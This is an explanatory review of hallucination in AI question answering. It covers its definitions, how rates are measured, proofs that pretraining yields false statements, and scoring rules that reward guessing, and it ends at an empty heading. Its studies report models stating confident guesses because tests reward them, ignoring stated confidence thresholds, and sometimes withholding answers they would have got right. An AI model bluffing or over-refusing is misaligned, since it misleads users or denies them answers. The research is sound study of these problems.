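# Hallucination in question answering and the checking of answers against sources

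## What counts as a hallucinated answer

In AI question answering, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that isn't supported by the source it should rest on. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" for their *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, though the initials don't match. All three answered without searching the web, and all three were wrong. A figure in the paper includes a real expansion, the Production Guild of Great Britain, and another acceptable reply, "I don't know".

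### How a model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, which at the start is the user's question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

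p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor in an answer's probability is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. After "PGGB stands for", a word beginning with P is presumably likely, and after "Polynomial", a word beginning with G. The procedure does not involve looking up the name in a list of organisations. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and its probability is calculated in the same way.

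The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state from those weights without looking anything up. It is often very accurate. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text. For statistical reasons, models are more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in a single obituary.

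The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question. The model still writes token by token, but its input now includes text that may contain the answer. Grounding means basing the answer on those documents rather than on parametric knowledge.

Models can hallucinate far less when they have access to sources. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares a model without documents to three commercial RAG products on 1,000 short factual questions, each asked three times. The model on its own gave a wrong answer about 56% of the time, and the products did so 2–3% of the time. The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products, and the conditions were favourable because the document collection held the answer to 982 of the 1,000 questions.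 *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that uses long conversations about law, medicine, research and code, with an instruction to cite sources. The best configuration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search.

### False or unsupported

People use "hallucination" for two kinds of error in an answer based on a source document. A statement can be false about the world, or it can be unsupported, meaning that a reader of the source could not rightly say "according to this, the claim holds". Defining this test exactly takes some care.

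The unsupported sense is the older one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. Researchers working on summarization then adopted it. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read 500 BBC articles alongside one-sentence summaries and mark whatever the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material the document doesn't contain. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. In the programs' summaries, calling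 Khan a "former London mayor" was an intrinsic hallucination, and renaming the candidate Nigel Goldsmith was an extrinsic one.

These terms fit less well when someone asks a chatbot a question with no document attached, and researchers have since used "extrinsic" in different senses. Maynez and colleagues used it for anything not in the document, whether true or false. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses it for statements that are factually wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for statements inconsistent with the model's training data. It is safer to write "false" or "unsupported" and say what the claim is being compared with.

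Liu and colleagues turn that advice into a formal definition. Whoever runs a test must specify a reference (what counts as true), a view (how much of the reference is available to the model) and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer is hallucinated if at least one claim is false. Suppose a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who studies general knowledge would call it correct. Neither is mistaken, because they are using different references.

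This works well as a checklist, but it is incomplete as a definition because it doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations. In another of the paper's examples, a model describes Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a population of two million. Nothing supports the number, but it doesn't count as a hallucination unless the tester adds a rule that whatever the source omits is false. That seems too lenient for question answering, where users would want to know about an invented number that nobody can check.

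### Lies, bad reasoning, bad retrieval and old facts

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, and nothing in the PGGB answers suggests that. Yona and colleagues describe errors that a model makes with real confidence as "honest mistakes", and they cite an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025) that fits the description. Models learned through training to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the ability did not carry over to hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model can't learn to report an error that its internal state does not represent.

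In an intermediate case, a model's internal state may mark an answer as doubtful while training has pushed the model towards a confident tone. Liu and colleagues call this an incentive error and exclude it. Kalai and colleagues put it near the centre of the subject, since they hold that hallucinations persist largely because tests reward guessing. The PGGB answers may or may not be incentive errors, and no reader could tell from the text. A definition that depends on the model's internal state is hard to apply, so it makes more sense to define hallucination by the statement and treat its cause separately.

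Fan and colleagues also exclude reasoning errors such as 1+1=3, where the model has the facts it needs but takes a wrong step. But the boundary isn't firm, since Kalai and colleagues treat a miscount of the letters in a word as a hallucination.

A retrieval error happens before the model writes anything. The search step fetches the wrong documents, so even an answer entirely faithful to them is wrong or irrelevant.

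Outdated answers are harder to classify. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, it answers Tokyo. That is false, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. A fact-checker would still mark it wrong. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. The model recalled its training data correctly, so better recall would not help, but a newer document would.

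### Hard cases

A true answer can be a hallucination in the sense that the source doesn't support it. Bang and colleagues give a model a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where the Games were held according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but unsupported. It is also a bad answer, because the user asked what the document says.

A correct statement that the source doesn't support is a less clear case. One of the summaries in Maynez and colleagues dated the London election to 2016, which is the right year, though the article never gives it. They call this a "factual hallucination" and are willing to accept it, on the grounds that a good summary may draw on background knowledge. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample (those that add information not found in the source) were wrong, so this exception would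 have covered few of them.

The number of hallucinations counted in a RAG product depends a good deal on the definition. Do Rosario and colleagues looked separately at the 18 questions whose answers were missing from their document collection. Google's product, which was instructed to rely on the collection and otherwise decline, answered in 53 of 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. It therefore hallucinated 20 times if the word means "false" and 53 times if it means "unsupported". An ordinary accuracy score gives full credit for the 33. The sample is small, but 53 looks like the more useful number for a company that wants answers from its own files. A model can often answer public trivia correctly from what it learned in training, but it would usually have learned nothing that could correctly answer questions about a firm's internal records.

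An answer can faithfully report a wrong source. If the model had answered "Mars", the document would have fully supported it. Whether the answer was true would then depend on its wording. "According to the document, on Mars" accurately reports what the document says, but "the Games took place on Mars" is false. The fault lies in the source, or with whoever chose it, and comparing the answer with the source won't reveal it.

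An answer that cites a real paper for something it does not contain counts as hallucinated. Fan and colleagues check whether each cited work exists and whether it contains the claimed content, and they count the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. In their example, a model cites the paper behind SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, and describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions were chosen because their answers should *not* change over time. The same applies to an invented percentage attributed to a real study, which is unsupported even if it happens to be right. These errors are easy to miss because looking up the paper only confirms that it exists. Checking the content takes much longer, and two postgraduates needed about ten hours to extract and judge some 120 claims.

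A model asked for the birthday of a person who never appears in its training text has about one chance in 365 of guessing the right day. If it does, the answer contains nothing false, but Fan and colleagues would still have to count it as a hallucination, because they require support from either the documents or the model's parametric knowledge, and the guess has neither. A lucky guess, however, looks exactly like recall. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their tests by asking about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, so that any detail the model supplies is an invention.

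Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would not count. A chatbot that replied "I'm not sure, but PGGB might be an investment fund" would be offering a hypothesis. The hedge must reflect the model's actual uncertainty about that answer, because a model that hedges everything gives its users no information. It is reasonable to want such hedges from a model, but this definition makes the classification depend on a hedge that the next person to repeat the answer may well drop.

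### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Published rates depend on all of these choices and on what the tester divides by. Suppose a model gets 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and it abstains, or declines to answer, on the other 10. The 30 wrong answers are 30% of all the questions, 33% of the 90 it attempted, and 75% of the 40 it did not get right.

Each of these is called the "hallucination rate" somewhere. Kalai and colleagues use the share of all questions, and Bang and colleagues use the share of attempts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses the share of questions not answered correctly. Its denominator includes partly correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

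The choice can reverse a comparison. Jackson and colleagues report 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-5, against 16% and 26% for Anthropic's smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku. The other two rates follow by arithmetic, if one ignores partly correct answers:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Example above | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30% | 49% | 22% |
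| questions attempted | 33% | 56% | 58% |
| questions not answered correctly | 75% | 81% | 26% |

Haiku does about three times better than GPT-5 in the bottom row because it was much better at abstaining. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. The middle row is the relevant one for someone who already has an answer, while the bottom row is for someone who wants a model that abstains when it can't answer correctly. The 81% is not the share of GPT-5's answers that were false.

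The bottom-row measure also gives odd results for strong models. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong, and never abstains, has a hallucination rate of 100%. GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, yet it tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the highest accuracy of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

Testers score long answers by claim, because one answer may contain dozens of statements. They split the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and report the share that fail. An answer with one bad claim in twenty has a failure rate of 5%, although the whole answer counts as hallucinated under the definition in Liu and colleagues. Outside coding, Fan and colleagues report shares of claims, so their rates can't be compared with any figure in the table. They also count only claims that come with a reference, which excludes any detail the model invents without citing anything.

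## Why learning from text leads a model to state false facts

False text in the training data can't fully explain why models state false facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model would hallucinate even if everything it learned from were true. Here "hallucinate" means to state something false, not something unsupported. They first made the argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), and revised it for *Nature*.

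The proof concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Post-training usually aims to reduce hallucinations, among other things.

### Judging statements and producing them

To write only true statements, a model must in some sense be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues express this intuition as an inequality.

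Suppose there are finitely many plausible texts, of which |V| are valid and the other |E| are errors. A text with any falsehood is an error, and "I don't know" is valid. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the training distribution, which by assumption contains no errors, and let p̂(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors.

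Now imagine a test that asks of each text, "Is it valid?" Half the items come from the training distribution. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. A base model can serve as the classifier, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a text valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and an error otherwise. (1/|E| is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.) The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is then:

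err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

The proof considers texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it classifies as valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects because the model gave them too little probability. If δ is small, the total probability of texts below the threshold must be roughly the same under the model as under the training distribution. Valid texts can account for only a little of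 the model's total, since there are at most |V| of them with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must come from errors.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, never abstains, and gives each of 365 days a probability of 1/365. Every date is below the threshold of 1/364, so δ is zero and the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 363/364, and the model's real error rate is 364/365.

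### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. It puts all its probability on a reply that the training text gives much less often, so its δ is large and the bound does not rule out an error rate of zero. The argument therefore needs a reason why pretraining would not produce such a model.

The reason is that pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training distribution, which is high when the model gives low probability to text that people wrote. Suppose texts above the threshold make up 40% of the training distribution but the model gives them a total probability of only 30%. If we multiply the model's probability for each of those texts by a factor s slightly greater than 1 and rescale all the probabilities to total 1 again, the loss falls, because its rate of change at s = 1 is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The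 size of that slope is δ. So whenever δ isn't zero, a simple adjustment would reduce the loss, and training that reaches a local minimum should have found it, assuming the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires agreement at only one threshold. The preprint reprints a chart from OpenAI in which the base version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained version much less so. The chart is suggestive, but Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the texts a model generates.

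Good calibration can lead a model to make false statements. The birthday model above is perfectly calibrated because it gives each date a 1/365 chance, which is the correct probability. But it writes down only one date, and the reader can't tell that the other 364 were equally likely. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a position paper, appears to take the opposite view, that hallucination is itself a kind of miscalibration, and warns that post-training makes calibration worse. Part of the disagreement is over what "calibration" means. A model whose wording matched its chances of being right would not state a 1/365 guess as fact, and this is consistent with the theorem.

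### Facts that appear once

The bound only matters where err_iiv is large. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn and use to classify words it has rarely seen, but birthdays don't follow a pattern. To quantify err_iiv for facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues define an "arbitrary facts" world in which each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of the other questions. The training data may also include "I don't know" as a response.

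If the training data never answers a question, the trained model can't depend on the answer. We can therefore treat that answer as if it were drawn only after training, which Kalai and colleagues call "the key trick" of the proof. The classifier then does no better than a coin flip on unanswered questions, so 2·err_iiv is at least about as large as the share of probability that belongs to facts the model has not seen.

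It may sound impossible to estimate how much is missing from a sample by looking at the sample, but there is an old method for it. Alan Turing devised it and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Kalai and Vempala were the ones who applied this to language models. In the later version, the singleton rate (sr) is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method gives

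err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The numerator in the first fraction is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for bad luck in the sampling.

Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates. Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and the data contains 100 million examples. Then 2/364 is about 0.005 and the sampling term is 145.5/10,000, or about 0.015. The bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ, so a well-calibrated base model should give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The sampling term is small only when there is a lot of data. With one million examples the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ, and with 10,000 it is negative and therefore useless.

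The number of singletons indicates how many other birthdays never appeared in the training data, and the model has to guess those. The theorem doesn't imply that the model will get the singletons wrong, since it may have memorised all of them. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated method that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. Its error rate in the birthday example is at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the best one could prove.

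For country capitals, by contrast, the singleton rate is about zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors.

Singletons can't account for invented references to books and articles, which have been among the best-known hallucinations. A published paper usually appears in several places, such as CVs, indexes and other papers, so the singleton rate for references should be low. These errors don't contradict the theorem, because it sets a minimum error rate, not a maximum.

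### Other causes of error

Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to poor models. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, even if both draw on the same text. In the classification frame, a model is poor if no setting of its weights separates valid texts from errors, or if training did not find a setting that does.

The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, predicted each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "she" and "he" sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from.

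In a more recent case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing facts did not cause DeepSeek-V3's errors.

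Errors in the training data also lead to false statements, because a model that predicts text well will reproduce popular misconceptions. Post-training removes some of these. Models can also err on unfamiliar prompts. A question about whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead may be rare in the training text, and a model may answer it as if it were a more ordinary question about feathers and lead. Other questions are too hard to compute. For example, a securely encrypted message has a definite decryption, but no feasible amount of calculation will find it.

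### How much the assumptions matter

Several of the proof's simplifications make its result stronger. It assumes that the training data contains no errors, that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in training, and that each answer can be written in only one way. Real conditions are less favorable in all three respects, so one would expect more errors than the bound requires.

The assumption that facts are independent is a more serious problem. In the arbitrary-facts world, knowing about other people never helps a model work out an unseen birthday. In reality, the model might have read about the person's twin or their fortieth birthday party. Whenever a model can work out an unseen fact from others, the singleton rate overstates how often it has to guess. Kalai and Vempala relax the assumption to allow some dependence between facts, such as nobody eating lunch in 1,000 places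 on one day, but they don't allow any unseen fact to be very probable. The bound is therefore most convincing for details that really are arbitrary, such as their example of who had a tuna sandwich where and why. If half of all posts about such details appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the ones it wrote.

The main bound also depends on the number of possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the term with |E| in the denominator is large enough to make the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, which covers errors from poor models but doesn't involve singletons.

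### An experiment with countable facts

Testing the singleton bound directly requires knowing how often each fact occurs in the training data, which companies rarely release. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) made their own training data from records in the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They repeated some records more than others to control the share that appeared once. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 records.

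Hallucinations rose steadily with the singleton rate, from about 0% of generated records when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when all were. The theory predicts this rise, but its size is harder to interpret. When every fact is a singleton, the bound is roughly 100% minus miscalibration, so a result of 50% is consistent with it only if miscalibration was very large. Miao and Kearns report that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and they say they used the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly.

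They then fine-tuned four small language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on 10,000 invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also tried to reduce hallucinations by making the smallest model less calibrated, repeating 5% of the examples ten times each late in training. Miscalibration rose, hallucinations fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Their explanation is that the model became overconfident about facts it had learned and so less often stated ones it hadn't.

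That seems to support the role of δ, although the effect depended on the model. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. This is consistent with the theorem, because a large δ allows a low error rate but doesn't cause one. However, the variation between models makes deliberate miscalibration an unreliable remedy.

Kalai and colleagues write that this work "largely corroborates" their theory. I would be more cautious, because the models were small, the facts were artificial, and the test was not fully independent.

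 The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", who are evidently Kalai and Vempala.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They use diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model is then wrong on every question from its own number onwards, which is infinitely many questions.

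The proof is valid, but its "truth" is a function built specifically to defeat the models, so it has little bearing on errors about birthdays. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, that infinitely many errors can still be very rare. For instance, infinitely many questions are over a million words long, but almost nobody asks one. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, even though the infinite set of errors remains. Since they assume nothing about how answers relate to one another, "enough" presumably means data that covers nearly every question people are likely to ask. Even so, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is wrong to infer from infinitely many failures that hallucination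 is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable and give a simple counterexample. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their practical claim to models that eventually answer something outside their training data. They also say that their theorem doesn't apply to models with access to external knowledge. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a system that declines so often still counts as a useful language model.

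Kalai and colleagues hold that errors are inevitable only for base models, because pretraining makes those models calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their earlier paper, despite its title, as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework to show that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. A model "innovates", in their terms, if it gives any probability to statements that were not in its training data. Such a model almost certainly hallucinates at least some of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of those it produces will be false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If it concentrates its probability on a single unseen statement, it has no basis for choosing a true one.

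This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which again suits arbitrary facts and little else. For example, a model that has learned the rules of addition can correctly calculate a sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't settle how far the result extends, either. They trained simple word-sequence models on about 2,350 customer reviews and counted an output as a hallucination if it didn't read like a review, so they tested coherence more than truth.

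For arbitrary facts, though, the conclusion seems right. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can avoid a false answer only by looking the date up or declining to answer. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations, although the usual tests reward guessing.

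## Why models guess when they could say they do not know

A base model guesses at facts it never learned. Developers could use post-training to teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to do so, because nearly all the tests that AI companies compete on give no credit for saying "I don't know".

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it beats "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that is 2% sure of an answer therefore maximizes its expected score by giving it, just as a model that is 98% sure does.

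Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, which allows for uncertainty about which answers the grader will accept. The grader accepts at least one of finitely many answers, so at least one of them has some chance of earning the point, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They also ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, once with the plain questions and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

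| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, with the note | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, with the note | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. It attempted far more questions than before but got only about 9% of the extra ones right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible, even though ordinary accuracy counts them all as failures.

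Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards, covering science, mathematics, programming and general chat. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for an abstention. It has an AI grader mark replies out of ten. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so a bluff may still score higher than an abstention.

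The weakest step in Kalai and colleagues' argument is the link between tests and how models behave. They accept that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. They claim that developers choose training data and methods by looking at scores, and so tend to keep whatever raises accuracy. This is plausible, but they don't show it happening in any company's actual decisions.

### A penalty that makes abstaining pay

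Taking points away for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. If the tester wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the right penalty is L = t/(1 − t), because the average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

and this is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 puts it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Ordinary accuracy is the case where the penalty and the threshold are both zero.

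A tester can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining and none for an error. Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to explain. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns 0.75, it makes sense to answer only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct.

Some school exams have penalized wrong answers for decades, and C. K. Chow published the theory in 1970. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the stakes. A made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and a single fixed penalty can't suit both. They call a stated rule an open rubric, and a question that leaves the rule out has a closed rubric. An open rubric also lets a model guess freely in a quiz without losing marks for holding back elsewhere.

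They would add these rubrics to popular existing tests. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of others that reward guessing. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could presumably learn to follow rubrics and still guess whenever a question came without one.

### The SimpleQA case study

To see whether open rubrics would change what developers choose, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They tried this with four leading reasoning models of the time on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, one of which asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

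The table gives the average score per question, first for the model alone and then with the consistency check:

| | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
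| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini, the check cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would not.

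When the questions state the rule, the check improves the score in every case, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Abstaining would be pointless with no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure there, which picks the better of the two answers. The small gains in the third column therefore don't measure the effect of abstaining. In the second column, the check already improves the score when the model is not told of any penalty, so the check is attractive mostly because of the penalty itself.

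Stating the rule does help in another way. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% with an instruction never to abstain, so a plain accuracy test had understated how much it could answer. With a penalty of 1, all four models also scored better on their own when they could see the rule, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models did much worse with larger penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the rule. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. By the formula above, a score below zero means that the share of attempted answers that were correct was below the threshold. When the instructions called for more than 90% confidence, for example, fewer than 90% of attempted answers were correct. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose,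 but not nearly enough.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

A model can abstain more under a stated rule without applying the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each, taken from successive stages of their post-training. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. A higher threshold should also raise abstention, but with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered it by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

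Lacking an estimate of how likely they are to be right can't fully explain why the models guess. Moon showed a model its own earlier answer, gave the probability that it was correct, stated the threshold rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the supplied probability, because some models also used their own assessment of the answer.

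The added line also made the models abstain too often. At a threshold of 50%, they answered only 7% of the questions. Moon compared this with a rule applied outside the model, which uses a fresh chat to ask whether the answer is correct, converts the reply into a calibrated probability and compares that with the threshold. With this rule, the models would have answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers would have been right. But the rule needs suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on trivia questions and used it on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, at a threshold of 75% it did worse than always abstaining.

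These were small models, and the four in the *Nature* study did respond to the threshold. But greater size doesn't seem to solve the problem. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar pattern in GPT-5 mini. They told the model it would receive +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and about 42% of the answers it gave on PopQA were wrong. Multiplying the penalty by 100 barely changed that figure (42.5%), while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 reduced it to 28.5%.

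The arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion that models understand rewards and ignore penalties. With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only above 99.4% confidence, so the model should have answered very little. With a reward of 40 for abstaining, it should never have answered, since even a correct answer earns only 1. Yet it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. The large reward seems to have made GPT-5 mini much more cautious without leading it to calculate what the scoring implied. Moon interprets the two studies together in much the same way, suggesting that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

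Giving models permission to abstain has large and inconsistent effects. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

The case for open rubrics as tests still stands. Developers may need a test that current models fail, and the penalty still rewards any company that trains its model to pass. But asking a model to answer only when it is at least 90% confident doesn't reliably make it do so, and a rise in abstention doesn't prove that the model is basing its abstentions on its confidence.

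### What training does to abstention

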